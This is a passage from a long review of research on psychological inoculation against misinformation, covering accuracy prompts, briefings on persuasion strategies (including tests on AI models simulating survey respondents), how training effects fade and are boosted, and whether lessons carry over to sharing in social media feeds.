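The researchers then combined the video with an accuracy prompt, a short reminder to consider whether a statement is true. Neither improved truth discernment alone, but together they did, by increasing belief in true headlines. A general rise in trust could not have produced this gain, because it would have increased belief in false headlines too.

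According to a summary by the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health, the researchers suspect that the video alone failed because people tend to overlook accuracy on social media. Pennycook explains this further in a podcast interview, *Gordon Pennycook on how to improve a prebunking technique*. He says that when people decide whether to share something, they think about whether it is important, whether it makes them look good and whether others will like it, and give less priority to whether it is true. The prompt is meant to make them give truth more priority.

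This explanation fits decisions about sharing better than judgments of accuracy. Pennycook and Rand's *Accuracy prompts are a replicable and generalizable approach* combined 20 of their own experiments, with 26,863 participants, and found that prompts improved the quality of the news people shared. People choosing what to share may well forget about truth. But asking people whether a headline is accurate already reminds them to think about accuracy, so it is less clear what a separate prompt adds. Perhaps a prompt before the video changes how people understand the lesson, so that they treat emotional wording as a reason to check a claim rather than reject it.

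Some independent evidence supports directing attention to accuracy. *Psychological inoculation strategies to fight climate disinformation across 12 countries* compared six inoculations, on scientific consensus, trust, transparent communication, morality, positive emotions and accuracy. Only the one that had people reflect on the accuracy of climate information made them better at sorting true statements from false ones. The gain was small, about 0.36 more correct answers on average. Because the accuracy exercise was a complete inoculation, the study doesn't show what an accuracy prompt adds to a lesson on emotional language.

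### A map of persuasion strategies

Guo and colleagues tried a different safeguard, a decoupling reminder that persuasive wording does not by itself make a claim false. They added it to a much broader lesson, based on 48 strategies they had found in 214,646 fact-checked claims and sorted into 13 groups. Six groups are forms of social influence, such as citing an authority or suggesting that everyone else agrees. Three involve hiding, distorting or inventing information. The other four are emotional appeals, appeals to fear, vivid imagery and conspiracy theories.

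The researchers also mapped which groups tend to appear together, by comparing the number of claims that use both with the number expected by chance:

lift = observed claims using both / expected claims using both

In Arabic, for example, 99 claims combined a conspiracy theory with an appeal to group identity, compared with about 43 expected by chance. That is a lift (the ratio of observed to expected claims) of 2.3. In Spanish, 36 claims combined the two, compared with 53 expected, a lift of about 0.7.

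Each claim had at most five labels, so a claim that already had several had little room for others. This limit can make it seem that using one strategy reduces the chance of using another. The researchers therefore calculated the expected number of times each pair would occur by chance, keeping the number of labels on each claim and the overall frequency of each strategy the same.

In all 15 languages with at least 3,000 claims, conspiracy theories appeared with fear and with fabricated information more often than expected by chance. Emotional appeals and appeals to authority often appeared together, but no more often than expected by chance. A trainer could therefore teach a more specific warning sign than emotion alone, such as a frightening story about a secret plot, backed by invented evidence. But fact-checkers had rated very few of these claims true, so the data can't show how much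 rarer this combination is in true statements.

### Five briefings

In July 2026, Guo and colleagues randomly assigned 749 American adults to five groups. One group got no briefing, one read an accuracy prompt, and one read only the decoupling reminder, which explained that a strategy "tells you how a claim is communicated, not whether it is true." The other two learned about all 13 groups of strategies, including how common each is and which tend to appear together, then practiced on three claims with feedback. One of these two also read the reminder, which completed the "full briefing."

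Everyone then rated how believable they found 20 claims, seven true and 13 false, on a scale from 1 to 7. The true claims came from news outlets and official sources, and an AI model wrote the false ones.

| Briefing | People | Belief in true claims | Belief in false claims | Gap | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 155 | 5.08 | 3.03 | 2.05 | 0.76 |
| Accuracy prompt | 154 | 5.09 | 2.92 | 2.17 | 0.78 |
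| Decoupling reminder | 155 | 5.08 | 3.12 | 1.96 | 0.76 |
| Strategies | 140 | 5.09 | 2.94 | 2.15 | 0.79 |
| Strategies and reminder (full) | 145 | 5.08 | 2.80 | 2.28 | 0.80 |

The full briefing widened the gap between true and false claims by 0.23 points compared with no briefing, but this difference was not statistically significant (the margin of error ran from a loss of 0.12 to a gain of 0.58). The gain equals 0.15 standard deviations, and a study would need about 700 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting it. The improvement in AUC was barely significant (p = 0.047), and only after the researchers excluded three people who had entered through a leaked survey link (p = 0.20 before the exclusion).

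The full briefing widened the gap by 0.42 points on claims about unfamiliar topics, compared with 0.04 on familiar ones. The researchers had planned to test whether the briefings' effects depended on familiarity, and found strong evidence that they did (p = 0.0004). They suggest that people who lack the facts rely more on how a claim is presented, so knowing the strategies helps them more. But participants rated their familiarity after the briefing, so the briefing could have influenced those ratings.

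Dropout may also have made the briefing look more effective than it was. Only 85% of people assigned to learn the strategies finished the study, compared with 92% in the other three groups, and most who left did so while reading the briefing. Those who stayed may have been more patient or motivated. To see how much this could matter, the researchers offset the better retention in the group with no briefing by removing either its ten highest or its ten lowest scorers. The estimated gain then ranged from 0.05 to 0.43 points. Dropout alone is therefore unlikely to have turned a loss into a gain, but the margin of error still includes no effect. The whole study took a median of 33 minutes with the full briefing, compared with 26 without a briefing.

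Belief in true claims hardly differed between the groups. For the full briefing, the data ruled out a change of more than about 0.19 standard deviations in either direction. This is encouraging, but it doesn't show that people would still believe the nursing home report. The true claims were plain statements of fact about subjects such as the theme of the 2024 World Economic Forum and the size of the crowd at the Paris Olympics opening ceremony. The researchers drew the false claims from a set of 240, of which the AI model wrote 192 with guidance on persuasion strategies. Someone who wrongly assumed that emotional claims are false would have been penalized very little in this test and might even have scored well.

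The plain wording may also explain why the reminder did not affect belief in true claims. People who learned the strategies without the reminder believed the true claims just as much, so there was no lost belief to restore.

### The same briefings for AI models

Guo and colleagues also gave the briefings to two small AI models, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Each model rated claims as 50 simulated American adults, whose profiles were based on real people's survey answers. The table shows average belief in the 40 true claims and in the false claims for which each model reported no factual knowledge.

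| Briefing | GPT-4o-mini, true | GPT-4o-mini, false | Gemini, true | Gemini, false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.03 | 3.75 | 5.26 | 4.38 |
| Accuracy prompt | 3.89 | 3.65 | 5.11 | 3.95 |
| Decoupling reminder | 4.19 | 3.78 | 5.45 | 4.17 |
| Strategies | 4.20 | 2.90 | 4.82 | 4.38 |
| Strategies and reminder (full) | 4.69 | 3.03 | 5.40 | 3.44 |

Learning the strategies without the reminder made Gemini worse at telling true claims from false ones. Its belief in true claims fell from 5.26 to 4.82, while its belief in false ones stayed the same, so the gap between the two halved from 0.88 to 0.44. With the reminder, belief in true claims rose slightly above its original level and belief in false ones fell by almost a full point. GPT-4o-mini's gap widened with or without the reminder.

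Gemini's belief in true claims fell even though they were plainly worded. Several of the claims cited the FBI or another official body, and the briefing listed appeals to authority as a persuasion strategy. Gemini may have treated a legitimate source as a warning sign. If so, the danger extends beyond emotional language to any technique that honest speakers also use.

Besides separating wording from truth, the models' version of the reminder told them to ask whether the claim was accurate, and to save their skepticism for claims that were both implausible and full of persuasion strategies. These added instructions are close to an accuracy prompt, so the experiment can't show which part of the reminder helped Gemini.

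The simulated adults also poorly predicted how much real people would gain. Across all 280 claims, the full briefing widened GPT-4o-mini's gap by 1.29 points, more than five times the gain in people. In a separate test, false claims became more believable when an AI model used knowledge of persuasion strategies to write them. The full briefing more than offset that increase.

### Do these programs make people doubt everything?

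Other ways of fighting misinformation can also reduce belief in true statements. *Prominent misinformation interventions reduce misperceptions but increase scepticism* (Hoes, Aitken and colleagues, 2024) tested fact-checks, media literacy tips and news coverage of misinformation on 6,127 people in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong. Each intervention had a conventional version and a revised version meant to cause less distrust. Participants saw two posts on a mock Facebook page, then rated the accuracy of three true statements and two false ones on a four-point scale.

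In the United States, five of the six versions reduced belief in false statements, by 0.14 to 0.37 points. Four of the six also reduced belief in true ones, by 0.10 to 0.13. In Poland, four versions reduced belief in true statements, but only the two kinds of fact-check significantly reduced belief in false ones. In Hong Kong, none of the effects was significant. The revised versions did no better than the conventional ones.

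The revised media literacy tips came close to technique-based training, which none of these treatments provided. They taught people to look for bias in how a story is presented, while the conventional tips were about spotting fake news. The revised tips reduced belief in true statements by 0.10 points in the United States and 0.16 in Poland, but did not significantly reduce belief in false ones in either country. The conventional tips did not significantly reduce belief in true statements in either country. Hoes and colleagues had expected the opposite because they thought attention to bias would encourage more careful judgment.

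A small drop in belief in true statements can outweigh a larger drop in belief in false ones when most statements are true. In the United States, fact-checks that named the politician responsible lowered belief in false statements by 0.35 points and in true ones by 0.11. If someone read 100 statements, five of them false, and these effects applied to every statement, belief would fall by a total of less than 2 points for the false statements and about 10 points for the true ones. The effects may be too brief to do this much harm, because all of them had disappeared when the researchers questioned the Americans again a week later.

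Meta-analyses that use each participant's answers can separate skill from suspicion across many experiments. *The Impact of Prebunking Interventions Against Misinformation on Discrimination Ability and Criterion* covers 30 experiments with 30,530 people. The table shows results from its main analysis relative to control groups, with 95% intervals in parentheses. A higher c means that people more readily judge statements false.

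| Approach | People | Change in d′ | Change in c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inoculation | 729 | 0.00 (−0.13 to 0.14) | 0.10 (0.01 to 0.21) |
| Media literacy | 5,015 | 0.08 (0.00 to 0.16) | 0.11 (0.05 to 0.16) |
| Accuracy prompts | 1,150 | 0.04 (−0.10 to 0.20) | 0.00 (−0.09 to 0.09) |
| Feedback | 57 | 0.15 (−0.21 to 0.51) | 0.21 (−0.09 to 0.53) |
| Payment for correct answers | 1,246 | 0.20 (0.09 to 0.31) | −0.02 (−0.09 to 0.05) |

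Inoculation made people more suspicious but no better at telling true statements from false ones. For example, someone who accepted 70% of true statements and 30% of false ones beforehand would accept about 66% and 26% afterward. Accuracy prompts alone changed neither suspicion nor discrimination, which is consistent with what Pennycook and colleagues found. Only payment clearly improved discrimination, and it didn't increase suspicion. Payment teaches people nothing, so they must already have had some skill they weren't using. This supports the idea that inattention to accuracy is part of the problem.

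The reanalysis by Simchon and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion about inoculation, favoring the games and videos. It had 37,025 participants, compared with only 729 people who received inoculation in the main analysis above, so its estimate should be more precise. The smaller analysis also can't rule out a modest gain in discrimination. But Lewandowsky and van der Linden, who worked on the larger analysis, are well-known advocates of inoculation, so an independent analysis would be more convincing than either.

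Training doesn't always make people suspicious of ordinary statements. In O'Boyle and colleagues' study of climate doom, trained participants rated doom headlines as more manipulative than the control group did (an average of 5.34 versus 4.40 out of 7). The two groups rated standard climate headlines almost identically, at 3.33 and 3.31. This shows only that trained participants did not start to see the technique where it was absent, and they could still have begun to reject true statements that used it.

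Averages across all true statements also can't show whether training makes people doubt the emotional ones. The registered plan for another meta-analysis, *How effective are interventions designed to help people detect misinformation?* (2024), includes separate results for news that does and doesn't fit people's politics, but no comparison of emotional and plain wording. Trainers will therefore have to check for this effect themselves.

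### A procedure for trainers

None of these studies tested all the safeguards together. The accuracy prompt has the best evidence, because Pennycook and colleagues tested it with emotional headlines, some of them true. Support for the decoupling reminder comes mainly from one AI model, but the reminder takes only a few seconds to read and no study found it harmful. A trainer could combine the safeguards as follows.

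1. Collect true emotional statements before writing the lesson. Court judgments, official inquiries and confirmed complaints are good sources, because they allow the trainer to establish that an angry accusation was correct. Write a plain version of each without changing the facts, then do the same for a set of false statements on similar subjects. Include accusations from different political sides, so that learners can't do well by believing only their own.

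2. Put the accuracy prompt before the lesson. It can be a single question, such as "To the best of your knowledge, is this true?", about a headline unrelated to the lesson.

3. Give the decoupling reminder as soon as the lesson has defined the technique, along with a true example. For the nursing home report, the lesson might say, "The writer is angry, and the inspectors confirmed that the man waited nine hours." Then tell learners to look for evidence when they notice emotional wording, instead of deciding straight away that the statement is false.

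4. Have learners practice on all four kinds of statement, with separate feedback on wording and truth, as with the hospital headlines. The practice statements should be different from those in the final test.

5. In the final test, compare trained people with a control group on true emotional statements alone, and count how often each group calls them false. Decide in advance how large an increase would be unacceptable. Suppose each person judges ten such statements and people's rejection rates have a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. With 400 people in each group, the test would measure the difference to within about 3 points.

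6. Calculate d′ and c separately for emotional and plain statements. Suppose that before training people accept 70% of true statements and 30% of false ones, whatever the wording. Afterward they accept 55% of true and 18% of false emotional statements, but 75% of true and 35% of false plain ones. Their d′ is still about 1.05 for both kinds, so they are no better at telling true from false. But c has risen from 0 to 0.39 for emotional statements and fallen to −0.14 for plain ones. These people have learned to distrust emotion and to trust calm falsehoods, and the trainer should revise the lesson before using it more widely.

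## Making the effect last

People forget lessons on manipulation much as they forget other things, so a test right after the lesson shows little about how they will judge messages a month later. *Psychological booster shots targeting memory increase long-term resistance against misinformation* (Maertens, Roozenbeek and colleagues, 2025) reports five preregistered experiments with 11,759 people in the United States on how quickly the effect fades and what slows the loss. The lessons took the form of a text, a game or a video.

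### How quickly the effect fades

The text told participants that nearly all climate scientists agree that humans are causing global warming, and warned them about a misleading petition that suggests otherwise. Participants then saw the petition and estimated what percentage of climate scientists agree (the correct answer is 97%). Among those who saw it straight away, the trained group's average estimate rose from 85% to 92%, while the control group's fell from 84% to 80%. Others saw it about eight or 29 days later.

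The game was *Bad News*, and its players rated how reliable they found misleading posts. The video was a 30-second version of the one on emotional language, and its viewers rated how manipulative they found manipulative and neutral posts. The table shows each lesson's effect compared with a control group, in standard deviations:

| Lesson | Right away | After 8 or 9 days | After 29 days |
|---|---|---|---|
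| Text on climate consensus | 0.74 | 0.38 | 0.28 |
| *Bad News* | 0.78 | 0.24* | Not significant |
| Video on emotional language | 0.30 | – | 0.23 |

*Not statistically significant.

The rows use different measures, so they can't show which format's effect lasts longest. The text also had an advantage, because it taught facts about one subject and the test covered those same facts. Maertens and colleagues cite a study by Basol and colleagues in which the effect of a text faded faster than that of a game when both taught techniques.

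The game may have kept some of its effect after nine days, but the margin of error ran from roughly zero to 0.50, and the experiment had about 135 people per group instead of the planned 220. These figures also cover only misleading posts, so even the initial effect of 0.78 may partly reflect suspicion of posts in general.

Maertens and colleagues compare the decline to the forgetting curve that the German psychologist Hermann Ebbinghaus described in 1885, in which people lose most of what they learned soon afterward and the rest more and more slowly. They describe the curve as exponential, but the text's effect does not fit a simple exponential curve. If it had kept shrinking by the same proportion each day as in the first eight days, only about 0.07 would have remained on day 29, not 0.28. Three measurements are too few to establish the exact shape, but they suggest that the first week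 or so matters most. They are also evidence against an older idea in inoculation research, that resistance grows for some days as people absorb the lesson.

In the published *Peer Review File*, an anonymous reviewer objected to calling a month "long-term" and to comparing such a short-lived effect to a vaccine. Maertens and colleagues kept both, but added that psychological inoculation generally protects people less than a vaccine does and wears off faster.

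### The first test as a booster

Maertens and colleagues write in their abstract that text and video lessons can remain effective for a month. But they write in their discussion that the video's effect lost significance within two weeks unless people received a booster, a shorter follow-up session meant to restore a fading effect.

The difference comes from how they tested people. In their third experiment, each participant took only one test, either right after the video or two weeks later. In their fifth, which produced the figure of 0.23, everyone took a test on the first day and another on day 29. In the discussion, they count the first test as a kind of booster, because rating posts makes people practice what they have just learned. By that definition, even the group in the fifth experiment that got no second lesson got a booster.

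Capewell, Maertens and colleagues (2024), in *Misinformation Interventions Decay Rapidly Without an Immediate Post-Test*, tested whether rating posts right after watching a training video makes its effect last. Two days later, people who had rated posts were still better than a control group at telling untrustworthy posts from neutral ones, by 0.42 standard deviations. For people who had only watched the video, the difference was 0.01. A second experiment, with a game instead of a video, gave very similar results. Unrelated videos shown alongside the lesson did not weaken it, so the effect seems to fade because of a lack of practice rather than distraction.

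Earlier experiments with *Bad News* had pointed the same way. *Long-term effectiveness of inoculation against misinformation* (2021) found that the game's effect lasted at least three months in people who took regular tests. In a second experiment without regular tests, it was no longer significant after two months. The supplementary data from Maertens, Roozenbeek and colleagues (2020) also cover true news. The table shows how far players' reliability ratings had moved since before the game, compared with those of people who played Tetris, in points on the rating scale:

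| Experiment | Posts | Right after the game | At the last test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular tests, three months | False | −0.53 | −0.53 |
| Regular tests, three months | True | −0.43 | −0.15 |
| No tests in between, two months | False | −0.42 | −0.15 |
| No tests in between, two months | True | −0.27 | +0.15 |

With regular tests, players remained just as doubtful of false posts, and their extra doubt about true ones shrank. That would be ideal, but each test had only three true posts, and the measure of doubt about them is unreliable, according to the supplement. The experiments were also small, with 118 and 110 people completing them.

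Because people who take the same test repeatedly may just remember their earlier answers, players in a third experiment rated different posts at the follow-up. Their average rating of false posts stayed low (2.83 right after the game and 2.79 later), which suggests they had learned something more general. The exception was emotional posts, whose average rating rose from 2.34 to 3.08. The new emotional posts may have been more believable, or the lesson on emotion may not have carried over to new examples.

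The same doubt applies to the video. People who took its test twice saw the same ten pairs of posts again on day 29, so some of the lasting effect may come from remembering their earlier judgments.

Most people who see a training video in an ad never take a test, so they may lose the benefit within days. The Instagram ad's apparent effect after five months is an exception, but van der Linden and colleagues polled only people who had chosen to watch at least half of it.

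### Three booster videos

About nine days after the first video, participants in the fifth experiment watched a second one. Some saw the original again. Others saw a threat booster, which used emotional music to warn them about manipulative content but did not explain how the manipulation works. A third group saw a memory booster, which explained the technique again without the music or the warning. A fourth saw an unrelated video. The table compares their technique recognition on day 29 with that of people who had seen only unrelated videos:

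| Second video | Effect | 95% interval | Reported retention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated video | 0.23 | 0.09 to 0.37 | 78% |
| Original video again | 0.25 | 0.12 to 0.38 | about 86% |
| Threat booster | 0.26 | 0.12 to 0.40 | about 86% |
| Memory booster | 0.44 | 0.30 to 0.58 | 100% |

An effect of 0.44 means the average person who saw the memory booster did better than about 67% of the control group, compared with 59% for those who got no booster. Maertens and colleagues say only that the memory booster did best "descriptively," and report no direct test against the other groups. Their figures imply an advantage of 0.21 over no booster, with a margin of error of about 0.14 before any correction for multiple comparisons. The advantage is probably real, but it could be small. People who rewatched the original video had seen a lesson just as recently, so recency alone doesn't explain the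 advantage.

The retention percentages are less useful than the effects themselves. They match each effect divided by 0.295, the video's effect on the first day among all 5,703 people who took the first test. By that calculation, the memory booster group retained 149% of the effect, which the paper reports as 100%. But only 2,220 of those people completed all three sessions on time. Suppose the initial effect was 0.35 (an invented figure) among these 2,220 because they learned more from the first video than those who dropped out. The group without a booster would then have retained 66%, not 78%.

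The evidence for boosters in the other formats was weaker. On day 29, the effect was 0.48 for people who had read the climate text twice and 0.28 for those who had read it once, but the difference was not significant. For *Bad News*, the booster was a five-minute version in which players chose three techniques to revise and used them in a new scenario. It helped them remember the original game, but their ratings of misleading posts on day 29 did not differ significantly from the control group's. Maertens and colleagues nevertheless list this shorter game among the boosters that worked.

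Maertens, Roozenbeek and van der Linden (2022), in *Reports on Task WP2.2 (inoculation and diffusion)*, tested a version of *Bad Vaxx*, a 15-minute game about vaccine misinformation, that ended with a feedback exercise. Each participant took one test on a random day within a month. The effect averaged 0.76 over the first ten days and was no longer significant after that, so one round of feedback did not make it last. Among people who played again around day 10, the effect was 0.43 on days 11 to 20 and 1.13 on days 21 to 30. The last figure is imprecise, with a margin of error from 0.34 to 1.93, and a booster is unlikely to grow stronger with time. Players also wrote messages to pass on what they had learned, but reading one did not significantly help people who had not played.

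### Why memory matters more than threat

Maertens and colleagues propose a memory-motivation model, in which how long the effect lasts depends mainly on how well people remember the lesson. Motivation also matters because people who care about resisting manipulation pay more attention and learn more. Classical inoculation theory relies on threat, but someone who feels threatened and knows to be careful still has to remember what to look for three weeks later.

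To test the model, the researchers gave participants a 12-question quiz on the lesson and asked how motivated they felt to resist misinformation. In all three formats, people who remembered more of the lesson were better at resisting misinformation. Motivation was a weaker predictor, and for the game it helped only indirectly, by improving memory. Repeating the lesson or reviewing its content improved memory in every format, but no booster significantly increased motivation.

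One gap in the evidence is that people who score well on a memory quiz may simply be more attentive, which would also help them spot manipulation. Another is that repeating the original video improved memory slightly more than the memory booster did (0.33 against 0.27) but barely improved recognition of manipulation. The quiz may partly explain this, because it included details such as which example the video had used. A person can remember that "serious accident" became "horrific accident" without being able to spot the same trick in a post about rents. For the effect to last, viewers probably need to remember the general rule, and they may have paid less attention to it the second time they saw the video.

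The experiment also can't show what a booster that raised motivation would do, because the threat booster didn't make people feel more motivated. John Banas, an inoculation researcher who reviewed the paper, doubted that the threat booster could have worked, because it gave people nothing to think through. Maertens and colleagues accepted the point. The results are a good reason not to use a booster that only warns people, but they don't show that the first lesson doesn't need a warning.

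### A schedule for people who judge over weeks

Someone who watches one video and then judges messages for three months will probably do most of that work after forgetting much of the lesson. The same is true in schools. *Investigating the Long-Term Impact of Misinformation Interventions in Upper Secondary Education* found no significant long-term effects from lessons built into particular subjects, and recommends repeated training in which students have to recall what they learned. A trainer could use the following schedule:

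| When | What to do | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Day 0 | Give the lesson, then have people rate new posts immediately | Tested after 2 days and after 29 days |
| Day 9 or 10 | Show a memory booster | Tested once, with results on day 29 |
| Day 29 or 30 | Test people on new posts, then show a second memory booster | The test is at a studied interval, but the second booster is extrapolated |
| Every four weeks until month three | Give a short test with feedback | Regular tests preserved the effect of *Bad News*, but the four-week interval and the use with videos are extrapolated |
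| After month three | Continue the monthly tests | Extrapolated |

The first test may bring the most benefit for the time it takes, since it lasts a few minutes and the effect was clear after two days only among people who took it. Day 9 may not be the best time for the booster, because the experiment with three booster videos used only one interval. If people will not start judging until three weeks after the lesson, moving the booster to just before they start would make sense, though this too is an extrapolation.

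In their reply to the reviewers, Maertens and colleagues predict that more than five boosters would make the effect last for many months. Memory research makes this plausible, because people usually forget more slowly after each review. But no one in their experiments received more than one booster, so a trainer who needs the skill to last half a year should test it during that time.

A booster should restate the rule and apply it to a new example. It should also repeat the decoupling reminder and include a true emotional statement, because practice could maintain people's suspicion as well as their skill. The results for the booster videos cover only technique recognition, so they can't show whether keeping people vigilant for a month makes them reject more true statements.

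For this reason, each later test should include true emotional statements and report d′ and c separately. If d′ has fallen since the first test, people are losing the skill and need another memory booster. If d′ has held steady but people reject more true statements, reviewing the technique again could lead them to reject even more. They should instead practice on angry statements that turned out to be true.

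## Getting people to use the skill unprompted

People can remember a lesson on manipulation for a month and still not think of it while reading. Most tests ask people directly whether a post is manipulative, so they don't have to notice on their own that the lesson applies. On a phone, "Heartless council RIPS the pool away from sobbing children" appears between a cousin's vacation photos and a soccer score, with no prompt. The reader has to notice that the lesson applies, recall it, use it on the post and then act on the result.

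People often fail to use a trained skill on new material or in a setting unlike the training, which psychologists call the transfer problem. In the experiment by Guo and colleagues, people explained each of their ratings in their own words. Even after the full briefing, only 4.1% of explanations for false claims named a strategy the briefing had taught, compared with 1.3% without a briefing. That is low for a lesson they had just finished, though people can use an idea without naming it.

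People can also change their opinion of a post without changing what they do with it. *I Don't Believe Misinformation, But I Might Share It* (Ancina, Zumbrägel and Krämer, 2026) found, in a study of 154 people using messaging apps, that refuting an argument in advance made misinformation less credible but did not make people less likely to share it.

### The emotional-language video in a scrolling feed

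*Limited effectiveness of psychological inoculation against misinformation in a social media feed* (Wang, Phillips and colleagues, 2025) tested whether training carries over to a mock platform that records how long people look at each post and whether they like or share it. First, 974 people who had received no training scrolled through real tweets on it. Negative tweets held their attention longer and got more shares, while positive ones got more likes. The mock feed therefore reproduced the pull of emotional posts that the training is supposed to weaken.

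Four randomized experiments with 3,832 people followed. Participants scrolled through part of a feed, watched either the 90-second video on emotional language or an unrelated one, and then scrolled through the rest. They could not skip the video. The researchers told them to browse as they usually would and to indicate whether they would like or share each post.

In the two experiments with real tweets, the video had no reliable effect on reading time, likes or shares. This is weak evidence against transfer, because a program had picked the emotional tweets by their positive or negative sentiment, not by whether they were manipulative. Someone who had learned to recognize manipulation would have no reason to stop sharing a friend's happy tweet about a new job.

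The other two experiments avoided this problem by using invented posts from the original tests of the video. In one, the feed mixed emotional language with the other four techniques from that series, such as scapegoating and personal attacks, and the video did not reduce sharing of the emotionally manipulative posts. In the other, emotional language was the only manipulation technique, and the video reduced sharing by 0.16 standard deviations, lowering the odds of sharing a manipulative post, relative to a neutral one, by about 20%.

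That effect is close to the 0.21 found in the original study, which showed people one post at a time. Wang and colleagues therefore suspect that the other content in the feed undermined the lesson more than the scrolling did. They also suggest that a run of clear examples right after the video may help people consolidate what they learned, much as an immediate test does. The successful feed was also shorter, at 54 posts instead of 80, so the mix of techniques may not explain the whole difference.

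Participants in the experiments were never asked whether they found the posts manipulative, so the results can't show whether they missed the technique or spotted it and shared the post anyway.

O'Boyle and colleagues measured both in their study of climate doom. Their 521 participants scrolled through 12 headlines, four of them doom headlines, and only afterward rated how manipulative the climate headlines were. When asked, trained people were better than the control group at telling doom headlines from standard ones, by 0.68 standard deviations. The table shows what they had done in the feed before anyone asked, as averages per person across the four doom headlines:

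| Action | Control group | Trained group |
|---|---|---|
| Disliked | 0.61 | 1.08 |
| Flagged | 0.06 | 0.23 |
| Shared | 0.32 | 0.18 |

These differences are roughly 0.2 to 0.4 standard deviations, so some people did use the lesson unprompted, but the effect was smaller than in the ratings. The feed also made the lesson easy to apply, because two-thirds of the headlines were about climate, the subject of the lesson's examples. More dislikes are a mixed success, since a platform that promotes posts with many reactions might show a widely disliked post to more people.

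### Hostile headlines that favor one's own side

People may be especially willing to share a manipulative post when it attacks their opponents. In *Inoculation reduces social media engagement with affectively polarized content*, Smith, Simchon and colleagues (2025) tried to discourage such sharing with a video about "hate pushers" who spread divisive posts. The video covered scapegoating, personal attacks and emotional language, with people in red ties and people in blue ties as the two sides.

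The first two experiments tested 1,624 British supporters and opponents of Brexit who had shared political posts before. Each person saw two headlines that favored their own side, one hostile and one not, and rated how likely they would be to click on or share them. The video lowered these ratings slightly, accounting for about 1% of the variation between people. But the drop was not significantly larger for the hostile headlines, so the video may have discouraged people from engaging with politics in general.

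In the third experiment, 1,652 American Democrats and Republicans read a short text instead and rated six headlines about abortion. The effect was larger, and this time it was stronger for hostile headlines than for ordinary ones. The text included example political headlines with the same kind of hostile words, which may have helped people see where the lesson applied. The country, issue and format had also changed, so the experiment can't show which change mattered.

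Three more experiments, with 1,878 Americans, tested whether the lesson changed people's own writing. In two, participants wrote their views on abortion after the lesson. In the other, they replied to a hostile post from the opposing side, such as one beginning "Abortion is murder, plain and simple." A program measured how closely their wording resembled a dictionary of polarized language, and the lesson made no difference to this measure in any of the experiments.

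Smith and colleagues suggest that the video taught people to watch for other people's hostility but never mentioned that they might be hate pushers themselves. Writing also takes different mental work from clicking, and people who knew that researchers would read their text may have toned it down with or without training. The measure may also partly explain the result, because the baseline score was about 0.54 in all three experiments, whether people were explaining their own views or answering an insult. Either they stayed unusually calm or the program could not detect much difference in tone.

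### A checklist before browsing

The most encouraging results come from McPhedran, Ratajczak and colleagues (2023), in *Psychological inoculation protects against the social media infodemic*. They showed 2,430 people in Britain 30 posts on a mock platform, 15 of them real examples of misinformation and 15 legitimate. Before browsing, one group read a checklist for judging a post's source, purpose, accuracy, relevance and format, with questions such as "Is this trying to grab my attention rather than give me facts?" This group then chose and ranked the three features they considered most important, and could not go back to the checklist later.

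This group liked misinformation about half as often as the control group did and reacted to it 42% less. Their odds of sharing it were 56% lower, though people in all groups shared so little misinformation (1.9% of the time) that this estimate is imprecise. The checklist's effect on reactions varied from post to post, more for politics and finance than for health. The study can't show which kinds of manipulation the checklist didn't help people resist, because it used only five misleading posts per topic and didn't sort them by technique.

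The checklist also made people more reluctant to engage with legitimate posts. Likes fell by 15% and reactions by 21%, much smaller drops than for misinformation. The drop in sharing is more worrying. The odds of sharing a legitimate post fell by roughly half, to between 0.39 and 0.68 times those of the control group. Sharing of misinformation fell by about the same amount, so the mix of what people shared may hardly have improved.

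A third group saw nine of the 15 misleading posts covered by warnings like Facebook's. The warnings reduced likes on misinformation by only 25%, but did not reduce engagement with legitimate posts. However, someone has to check a post before a platform can label it.

### An attempt on Twitter

People in a mock-feed experiment know that someone is watching. Roozenbeek, Lasser and colleagues (2025), in *Misinformation interventions and online sharing behaviour*, ran a 30-second version of the emotional-language video as an ad on Twitter. They found no meaningful change in what people posted or retweeted. But only about 7.5% of the users in their data could have seen the ad, and Twitter did not reveal which ones. Any effect would have been nearly impossible to detect, so the result is weak evidence about whether the video works.

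A lesson is unlikely to have a large effect on sharing, because six conditions must hold before it changes what a person shares. The person must share misleading posts, and do so by accident rather than out of loyalty to a cause. They must be open to the lesson and pay attention to it. Then, before the effect fades, they must see a misleading post that they would otherwise have shared. If half of the remaining people met each condition, fewer than two in 100 would change what they shared.

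Forecasts can hide this difficulty. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) estimates what such videos would do on Twitter by assuming that lower susceptibility to misinformation reduces sharing proportionally, and that the effect lasts a month. The feed experiments give little support for the first assumption, and the video's effect fades quickly without practice, which is evidence against the second.

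### What helps people apply a lesson

The studies differ in how closely the test matched the lesson and in how much else competed for attention:

| Test | Match with the lesson | Other content | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feed of real tweets | Loose | Many subjects | No reliable change |
| Feed of invented posts | Close | Four other techniques | No change in sharing |
| Feed of invented posts | Close | Neutral posts only | Less sharing of manipulative posts |
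| Climate feed | Close, same subject | One-third unrelated | More dislikes and flags, slightly less sharing |
| Partisan headlines, rated singly | Close | None | Less intended engagement, often with ordinary headlines too |
| Writing about abortion | Loose | None | No change |
| Checklist, then 30 posts | Broad | One post per screen | Less engagement, including with legitimate posts |

A close match seems necessary for a selective effect, but it isn't enough, since the video failed in the feed that mixed five techniques. The comparison between the two feeds of invented posts is the best evidence that distractions matter, because the other rows differ in too many ways to isolate one cause.

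Prompts also matter, and several of these tests included one. Rating a single headline makes people stop and consider it, even if the question is only about sharing. McPhedran and colleagues told everyone at the start that some of the posts might be misinformation. The control group got the same warning, so the warning alone can't explain the difference between the groups, but it may have reminded the trained group to use the checklist.

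Even small changes in wording can act as a prompt. *Question framing affects accurate-inaccurate discrimination in responses to sharing questions* found that people's sharing decisions separated true from false information better when the question asked them to respond to claims "to the best of your knowledge" rather than to consider stories. The same change made no difference when the question was already about accuracy. This fits other evidence that people separate true from false less well when deciding what to share than when judging accuracy. Gawronski, Ng and Luke found this with political headlines, and Pennycook, McPhetres and colleagues (2020) found it with claims about COVID-19 in *Fighting COVID-19 Misinformation on Social Media*.

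### Training alone or a checklist at the moment of judgment

Whether to rely on training alone depends mainly on who controls the setting where people decide what to share. An advertiser can show a video to millions of people but can't intervene when they read the next angry post, so training alone is its only option. It should expect people to give better answers to direct questions but to change little about what they share.

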